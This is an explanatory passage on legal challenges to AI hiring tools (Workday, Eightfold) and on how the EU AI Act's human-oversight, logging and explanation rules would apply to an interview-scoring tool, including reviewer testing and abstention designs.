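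Workday also confirmed that it can see information an ordinary rejection email would not contain: which customers have turned on AI features and, with a customer's consent, which score an applicant received. Its contracts normally bar it from looking at applicants' personal data unless a court orders it to. In July 2025 Lin expanded the case to include applicants screened by the AI features of HiredScore, a company Workday had bought, and required Workday to identify the customers that used those features.

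In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. People who fit the definition of a class generally don't have to sign up, unlike the members of a collective. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, reports the plaintiffs' claim that rejection rates differed from expected rates by more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women.

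These numbers make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the gap. Suppose employers reject 90% of applicants in one group of 500,000 and 91% in another group of the same size. That difference is about 17 standard deviations from zero. With only 5,000 people in each group, it would be 1.7, which courts would usually attribute to chance. In both cases the selection rates are 10% and 9%, so the impact ratio is 0.9, above the 0.8 guideline. The plaintiffs also need to show how large the gaps were, and that the software caused them.

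Law360 reports that Workday doesn't have to hand over its bias-testing data in discovery, because attorney-client privilege protects it. This gives companies a reason to have their lawyers commission such tests.

The missing ages are a more serious problem for the 15,000. Workday says the plaintiffs' data don't include applicants' ages, so their expert couldn't analyse age. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation dates or work experience could stand in for age. Without some estimate of age, the plaintiffs will find it hard to prove that the software disadvantaged older people.

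### Workday's account of who decides

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to reject the class action and break up the age-discrimination collective. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It says recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. The three disputed features are Candidate Skills Match, a second that measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and a third that finds past applicants for new jobs. Workday says that two companies built them with different data, and that each customer chooses whether to turn them on. Most customers have never used Candidate Skills Match, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

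Workday's strongest argument is that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people in the collective. In their statements to the court, applicants describe rejection or silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

This weakens any argument based on the rejections alone, but it doesn't rule out bias in the software, because most applications fail at any employer. A better test would compare the age gap in interview rates with the feature on and off. Suppose that, at employers with it off, 12% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones get an interview. If the rates at otherwise similar employers with it on are 12% and 6%, the larger gap suggests that the software is responsible. If they are still 12% and 10%, the cause of the gap is probably something else, such as the recruiters. This test, too, requires the applicants' ages.

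Workday's argument that people make the decisions is weaker on its own. A spokesperson told ITPro that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Reviewers in the two hiring experiments also had full control, yet the Americans mostly copied a biased tool and the Europeans largely ignored theirs. If Workday's customers vary this much, the variation helps Workday argue that one trial can't settle everyone's claim, but it doesn't show that the software had no effect on any customer's decisions.

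Lin plans to hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue one at a time, but the plaintiffs say cost and complexity make this unrealistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The plaintiffs now have less support from the government than when the case began. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission backed Mobley at an earlier stage, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and directs agencies to make enforcing it a low priority.

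The order can't repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991, so private plaintiffs like Mobley can still sue. The order hurts people who can't find a lawyer more. The commission can investigate an employer at public expense, but applicants can now expect less help from it with complaints based only on disparate impact.

### A candidate score as a consumer report

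The case against Eightfold is about secrecy rather than bias. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two Californians with backgrounds in science and technology, sued in a state court on 20 January 2026. They allege that Eightfold secretly collected information about applicants from the internet and other sources, and used it to score each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5. According to the complaint, employers often discarded people with low scores before anyone looked at their applications. "I think I deserve to know what's being collected about me," Kistler told the New York Times.

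Kistler and Bhaumik rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Besides credit reports, the Act covers reports on people's character or personal characteristics that a "consumer reporting agency" supplies for employment decisions. ChoicePoint's file on Catherine Taylor is a familiar kind of consumer report. They argue that Eightfold's scores and profiles are consumer reports too.

If they are right, an employer would have to tell an applicant about the report and get her written permission before obtaining it. Before rejecting her because of it, the employer would have to send her a copy and a summary of her rights. She could also ask Eightfold for her file and dispute any errors, which Eightfold would generally have to investigate within 30 days. If the software had missed her certificate, she could point this out while the job was still open, whereas in Colorado the explanation may come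 a month after the rejection.

The act would do less for an applicant whose data are correct. An applicant can dispute a false job title, but it is hard to prove that a prediction of 2 out of 5 is inaccurate. The section on access to files also exempts "risk scores" and "predictors", so Eightfold might not have to disclose the score if she asked for it. The copy she gets from the employer would presumably include the score, but nothing in the act clearly requires an explanation of how Eightfold calculated it.

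Eightfold denies the allegations. "We do not scrape social media and the like," its spokesman told Reuters (quoted in Jacobs, *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce*). The company says its data come from candidates and from the employers that use its software. The source of the data matters because the act excludes reports that contain only a company's own dealings with the person. National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) suggests that Eightfold could also argue that it doesn't assemble or evaluate information to supply reports to others.

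TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* similarly argues that a company selling database software doesn't become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it. That seems right for a product that only holds an employer's files. It is less convincing for Eightfold, which says its models draw on more than a billion professional profiles and adds its own predictions about each candidate. The act covers companies that evaluate information as well as those that collect it.

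In 2024 the CFPB issued guidance that treated algorithmic hiring scores as likely consumer reports, which supported the plaintiffs' position, but it later rescinded the guidance. The court had not yet decided whether such scores are consumer reports when National Law Review published its account in late February 2026.

The plaintiffs could win without proving that the scores were biased or kept anyone from getting a job. The act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation. If a million applicants each had one such claim, Eightfold would owe between $100 million and $1 billion, which is a strong reason to settle or to start sending notices.

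### A lawsuit or a letter

Mobley will have waited four years by the March hearing, which is only about whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group. By comparison, a lender has 30 days to tell a rejected borrower its decision, and a company in the EU usually has a month to answer a request for information under the GDPR. Mobley also needed lawyers and a statistical expert, while a borrower who wants a lender's reasons only has to write a letter.

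If the plaintiffs prove their case, the court could order Workday to change its software, which would help even applicants who had never heard of the lawsuit. But even if Mobley wins, he may never learn why any particular employer rejected him. A settlement might give the other applicants a small payment without explaining why they were rejected.

People also need some information before they can sue. There have been few lawsuits over these tools, and experts cited by Boursorama think one reason may be that many applicants don't know employers use them. Mobley became suspicious because of the hour an email arrived. Kistler and Bhaumik had applied through web addresses containing Eightfold's name.

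## The EU AI Act's oversight rules applied to a recruitment tool

American applicants usually learn about a hiring tool after it has counted against them, if at all. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that treats AI systems somewhat like other products that can cause harm, requires companies to make sure, before selling a hiring tool, that people can oversee it. Employers must appoint people who are able to oversee it. Most of these duties begin on 2 December 2027.

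Suppose a developer sells software that scores recorded interviews. An employer uses it to fill 60 customer-service jobs and asks 600 applicants to record ten minutes of answers each. The software transcribes the answers, scores them from 0 to 100 on criteria such as dealing with complaints, and recommends the 150 highest-scoring applicants. A recruiter then decides whom to invite to a live interview.

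### Why the tool counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk because they can seriously affect people's lives. Its recruitment entry covers systems that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). Our tool evaluates candidates, so it is high-risk even if it works well.

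The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, such as those that do only a narrow preparatory task. Software that matches each recording to the right vacancy might qualify. A tool that profiles people can't qualify, and scoring someone's suitability for a job is profiling. The rules therefore still cover the tool even though a recruiter makes the final decision, whereas in New York or California that might exempt it.

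Since February 2025, the Act has banned most AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as their face or voice, and the European Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job candidates. Interview software may score an applicant's answer about calming an angry customer, but it may not infer from her voice how anxious she is.

### What the developer has to build in

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The developer can build safeguards into the software or tell the employer which ones to put in place. Either way, the overseer must be able to:

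- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when something goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The interview tool's developer might have to warn employers that the speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents. The developer should also explain what the score measures.

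The duty on automation bias looks weak because being aware of a problem doesn't necessarily change what people do. In the European hiring experiment, telling reviewers that a tool discriminated didn't make them follow it less. A developer could comply more convincingly by hiding the score until the recruiter has watched the recording.

The recruiter has to be able to override both the tool's recommendations and its rejections. If the dashboard shows only the 150 recommended applicants, the recruiter can reject any of them but can't advance anyone else.

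A stop button protects only people the software hasn't scored yet. If somebody discovers an audio fault after 400 of 600 interviews, pressing the button helps only the remaining 200 candidates. To find out which of the first 400 were affected, the employer needs a record of how and when the software scored each interview, which is one reason the Act requires these systems to log events automatically.

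Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on recruitment tools that use another company's general-purpose AI model. They warn that the tool's developer may lack technical information it needs to show that it complies with these duties, and that employers may then struggle to oversee the tool. Article 25, as amended in 2026, requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer will get. How useful this agreement is to a small developer will depend on its bargaining power with a large AI company.

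### What the employer has to do

Article 26 requires an employer to follow the developer's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. If the tool appears to pose a serious risk, the employer must suspend its use and tell the developer.

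The "support" that the Act requires for overseers presumably includes enough time to do the job, but the Act doesn't set a minimum. It also has no equivalent of the Platform Work Directive's ban on punishing overseers for overriding the software, so a recruiter who invites many low-scoring candidates might reasonably worry that this will count against her at her next appraisal.

Until Article 26 applies, the Act demands less training. Article 4 requires employers to support their staff's "AI literacy", but since July 2026 it has said that they needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A general online course about AI might satisfy Article 4, but it is unlikely to make a recruiter competent to oversee an interview scorer.

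The recruiter may also not be suited to overseeing the tool alone. Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 calls for someone on the loop, whereas people usually read Article 22 of the GDPR as calling for someone in the loop. One person can do both jobs, but Baum and Laux treat combining them as a problem that the design has to address. If our recruiter has come to rely on the scores, she isn't well placed to notice that herself. The employer could have her decide about individual applicants while an analyst watches for patterns and stops the tool if necessary.

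### An explanation even when a person decided

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an employer or other deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system (DATUREX, *Art. 86 AI Act*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

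The biggest difference from the GDPR is that human review doesn't end the right to an explanation. If the recruiter watches the recording carefully before rejecting the applicant but still relies on the score, the employer must give her an explanation under Article 86. In a good explanation, the employer might tell her that the software scored her answers at 58, that her lowest mark was for dealing with complaints, and that the recruiter agreed because she never described how she had resolved one. If she did describe it and the software missed that part of the recording, she would know what to complain about.

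In other ways Article 86 is narrower. It doesn't cover a simple yes/no rule that isn't AI, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It also gives no right to have someone reconsider the decision. It is less clear whether the employer must explain how different answers would have changed the score, which is the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested in Dun & Bradstreet. The phrase "main elements" in Article 86 could require that or only a few general sentences.

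### Whether the delay reaches Article 86

The new dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). It postponed the application of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain Articles 14 and 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for recruitment tools and most other uses in Annex III. The omnibus is separate from the unfinished proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR.

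The omnibus didn't postpone Article 86 itself. Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for the parts listed there, and Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, isn't listed. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, warns more generally against assuming that every deadline has moved.

An applicant who invoked Article 86 now would still have trouble, because it covers only high-risk systems and the omnibus delayed the rule in Article 6 that makes a system high-risk. An employer could argue that no recruitment tool is legally high-risk before December 2027. The applicant could reply that Annex III already identifies these tools, and that the legislators could have delayed Article 86 too but did not.

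The employer has a better argument under Article 111, which applies the Act to "operators" of older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the new date in December 2027. Operators include both the companies that sell a system and the employers that use it, and every tool now in use predates the deadline. Read literally, the article exempts employers from Article 86 too. The accompanying recital is mostly about selling more copies of an existing product without new certification, which suggests that the legislators had developers in mind. But the article is broader, and until a court rules on it, applicants would be safer relying on the GDPR.

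The same exemption could weaken the oversight rules after 2027. A private employer could buy our interview tool in November 2027 and use it for years without Articles 14 and 26 applying, as long as nobody significantly changed its design. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. Developers update software often, so the exemption may not last long, but that depends on which updates count as significant.

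### What an effective overseer needs

The Act lists what overseers must be able to do, but a person can have all these abilities on paper and still catch nothing. Sterz and co-authors proposed four conditions for effective oversight, summarised by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. On this view, oversight is effective only if the person has all four:

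- **Causal power:** she can change what happens. Our recruiter must be able to invite someone with a score of 30.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough to recognise a risk and deal with it. She needs the recording, the criteria and an account of the software's usual mistakes.
- **Self-control:** she is in charge of her own actions. Someone exhausted after six hours of recordings may not be.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly. A bonus for clearing the queue quickly would get in the way.

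Articles 14 and 26 mostly address the overseer's power and knowledge. They address fatigue and motivation only indirectly, through the employer's duty to provide support, but fatigue and poor motivation may explain failures that training can't fix. The Polish counsellors had the power to change a profile, but they had little time to do so and little to gain from it.

Even an overseer who meets all four conditions for individual cases may miss a problem with the whole system. If the software gives women slightly lower scores than men for similar answers, nobody can see this in one recording. In their 2026 framework, Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into layers. Some people check individual outputs in real time, others look for patterns and change the system, and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. People in each layer have to tell the others what they notice.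 If three recruiters separately find that the software misheard applicants with poor microphones, someone has to connect the three reports.

Gaube and colleagues tested a template for documenting oversight on four uses of AI: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down people's roles and decision thresholds revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight, and that each might leave it to the other. This was a planning exercise, so it doesn't show that the template improves decisions. But the template takes little effort to use, and an organisation chart listing both overseers would probably not have shown this problem.

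### Hiding the score at first

As in the Colorado example, the employer could have the recruiter write down her own view before she sees the software's score. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgment independently of the software from people who use it to form their judgment, and only the first group can provide an independent check.

If each review takes 15 minutes, including notes, reviewing all 600 applicants would take 150 hours, compared with 37.5 hours for the 150 whom the software recommends. Nearly all of that time is spent watching the recordings, so hiding the score from reviewers would add very little. If nobody watches the other 450 recordings, those applicants' rejections are probably solely automated, and the employer needs one of the GDPR's exceptions.

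Little direct evidence supports this design in hiring. The best argument for it is indirect and comes from experiments in which people often failed to correct an AI's mistakes once they had seen its answer. The employer should record the recruiter's judgment both before and after she sees the score. If her first judgment is right more often than her final one, the score is making her decisions worse.

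### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The employer could test its recruiters as Uber could have tested its reviewers, by mixing in cases with deliberately wrong results. Airports use a similar method, with software that adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The employer should use recordings of actors or consenting past applicants, so that no real candidate loses a job because of a test.

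The test should also include recordings with correct scores, because a recruiter who overrides everything would catch every planted error. Twenty recordings of each kind, at 15 minutes each, would take 10 hours. If the recruiters together catch 14 of the 20 errors, their detection rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from just under 50% to about 85%. The employer would need to combine results from several rounds of hiring before drawing firm conclusions, especially about any one recruiter.

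A good interview is also harder to define than a weapon in a suitcase, so several experienced people would have to agree in advance on who should have passed. The results would apply only to the kinds of error the employer planted. A recruiter who notices that a brilliant answer scored 12 may still miss a small bias that affects hundreds of applicants.

Despite these problems, this design is the most useful, because it measures whether reviewers catch errors, which is what Article 14 is supposed to achieve. The other designs make reviewers more likely to catch errors but don't measure whether they do.

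### Limiting the number of reviews

If each recording takes 15 minutes to review, a recruiter who spends six hours a day on reviews can handle 24. Five recruiters would need a working week to review the 600 applications. An employer could set a firm daily limit of 24 and have the software stop assigning cases when a recruiter reaches it.

Faas and colleagues held workshops in which four small groups of computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were meant to generate ideas for better software and didn't compare different workloads, so they don't show whether 24 recordings a day is the right limit.

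A limit may also do little good if managers still reward speed. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that encourage people to accept the AI's output quickly. With a limit of 24, a recruiter could still skim every recording in a morning. To detect this, an employer would have to check how much of each recording she played, which is intrusive but easier than guessing from her decisions.

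### Adding a second reviewer

The Act requires two people to verify a match when AI identifies someone remotely from biometric data, with some exceptions. It doesn't require this for hiring. Having a second recruiter watch all 600 recordings would double the viewing time to 300 hours, and two people who see the same score may make the same mistake.

Reviewing only the cases in which the first recruiter disagrees with the software would take less time: 15 hours if there are 60 of them. However, it would miss every mistake that the recruiter and the software share, and only disagreement would lead to extra scrutiny, as it did in Poland. The employer could solve both problems by adding 60 randomly chosen cases in which the recruiter and the software agreed, which would take another 15 hours. The second reviewer shouldn't see the score or know whether the first recruiter agreed with the software.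 Given the problem Gaube and colleagues found with two overseers, the employer also needs to decide in advance who makes the final decision.

### Recording overrides

For every applicant, the employer could record the score, the recruiter's first view, her final decision and a short reason for it. If this takes a minute per applicant, it adds 10 hours. The recruiter should have to give a reason whether or not she agrees with the software, so that agreeing isn't easier.

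The analyst can then look for patterns in the overrides. If recruiters keep raising scores for applicants from one region, the speech recognition may be less accurate for that region's accent. But the analyst can't tell from a log which overrides were right, so a pattern is only a reason to investigate.

To check whether recruiters override the software more often for one ethnic group than another, the employer needs sensitive data that it normally can't use. The omnibus lets employers process such data in exceptional cases when it is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, but it doesn't require them to check for bias. The six-month minimum for keeping the software's logs is also short compared with a lawsuit like Mobley's, which has already lasted more than three years.

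### Letting the software say it doesn't know

When an applicant's answer contains too little evidence to score, the software could make no recommendation and pass the case to a recruiter. For example, an applicant who forgets to mention how she resolved a complaint may still handle complaints well.

*When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested this idea on 540 interview answers written by a language model for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. The simplest method gave each answer three scores from 1 to 4, recommended the candidate if the average was at least 3, recommended against the candidate if it was 1.5 or less, and otherwise abstained. A second language-model method asked whether the answer contained positive, negative or insufficient evidence on each criterion. Alsayed then added a check that any quotation used as evidence appeared in the answer.

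The full version also tested whether wording affected the recommendation. The language model had written a standard, a conversational and a concise version of each answer. If the three had the same meaning but didn't all get the same definite recommendation, the software abstained on all of them. The table compares the results for the final 216 answers with reference judgments made mostly by AI.

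| Method | Recommendations | Abstentions | Recommendations that differed from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 154 | 62 | 3 (1.9%) |
| Evidence | 200 | 16 | 9 (4.5%) |
| Evidence and quotations | 195 | 21 | 8 (4.1%) |
| Evidence, quotations and wording | 184 | 32 | 7 (3.8%) |

Abstaining more often reduced disagreement, but the full version had no clear advantage over simple scores. Compared with the evidence method, the full version abstained 16 more times and avoided two disagreements, or eight extra abstentions for each. Using the simple scores led to 46 more abstentions and avoided six disagreements, or slightly under eight for each. An employer could get much the same trade-off by setting the software to abstain on mid-range scores.

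The wording check did especially poorly in this final test. It caused 11 extra abstentions, and in ten of those cases the original recommendation had agreed with the reference. It did better in an earlier round, where 11 of its 26 extra abstentions prevented a disagreement. It would also be awkward to use on real applicants. They answer a question once, so the employer would need another AI to rewrite each answer, and differences in wording might matter for a job that involves talking to customers.

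If the employer's 600 applicants resembled the test answers, the full version would send about 89 to a recruiter, who would need 22 hours to review them. The evidence method would send 44, which would take 11 hours. The extra 11 hours would avoid only about six disagreements.

Alsayed does not claim that any of these methods makes hiring more accurate. Models wrote the answers, and the same family of models made most of the reference judgments, so a disagreement with the reference may be the reference's mistake. The results suggest that abstention should focus on answers with little evidence. The evidence method disagreed with the reference in 12.1% of its recommendations on answers written to contain too little positive evidence, and in none on answers written to contain enough.

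Abstention also doesn't help when the software is wrong with high confidence. If the employer automatically rejects everyone the software recommends against, those people get no human review, even if a recruiter carefully reviews the uncertain cases. When the software abstains, the employer must make sure that the candidate isn't rejected by default because the recruiter ran out of time.

### The missing measure of effectiveness

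Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or a maximum number of correct results they may wrongly change. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize the Act for lacking quantifiable measures of fairness. They add that human oversight depends on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, which research gives reasons to doubt. They cite the 2021 draft, but the final text also lacks these oversight thresholds and fairness measures.

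A defender of the Act can reply that one number couldn't sensibly cover job interviews, exam marking and border control. A required override rate would be worse than none, because recruiters could meet it by changing results at random. The Act also requires developers to test their systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and those measures could include the performance of the people using the tool. Gaube and colleagues offer a starting point: they judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

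This is a good argument against a universal threshold, but not against requiring employers to measure how well their oversight works. Our employer could report what share of planted errors its recruiters caught and how often they overrode correct scores, and a regulator could decide whether that was good enough for the job. Without such a requirement, an employer can cite its training records and override button as evidence of oversight. The developer generally assesses its own recruitment tool. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently need assessment by an outside body.

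Technical standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail. A developer that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. But the standards are late, and legislators gave this as one of the main reasons for moving the date to December 2027. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Kowalski (2026), a lawyer, reports that even the Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk was still a draft in August 2026, but advises companies to prepare anyway.

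The omnibus urges the Commission to have the standards and guidance ready in time, but the new date applies even if they are late again. Developers would then have to decide for themselves what effective oversight means. An employer that starts planting errors now to test its recruiters would at least know how many they catch.
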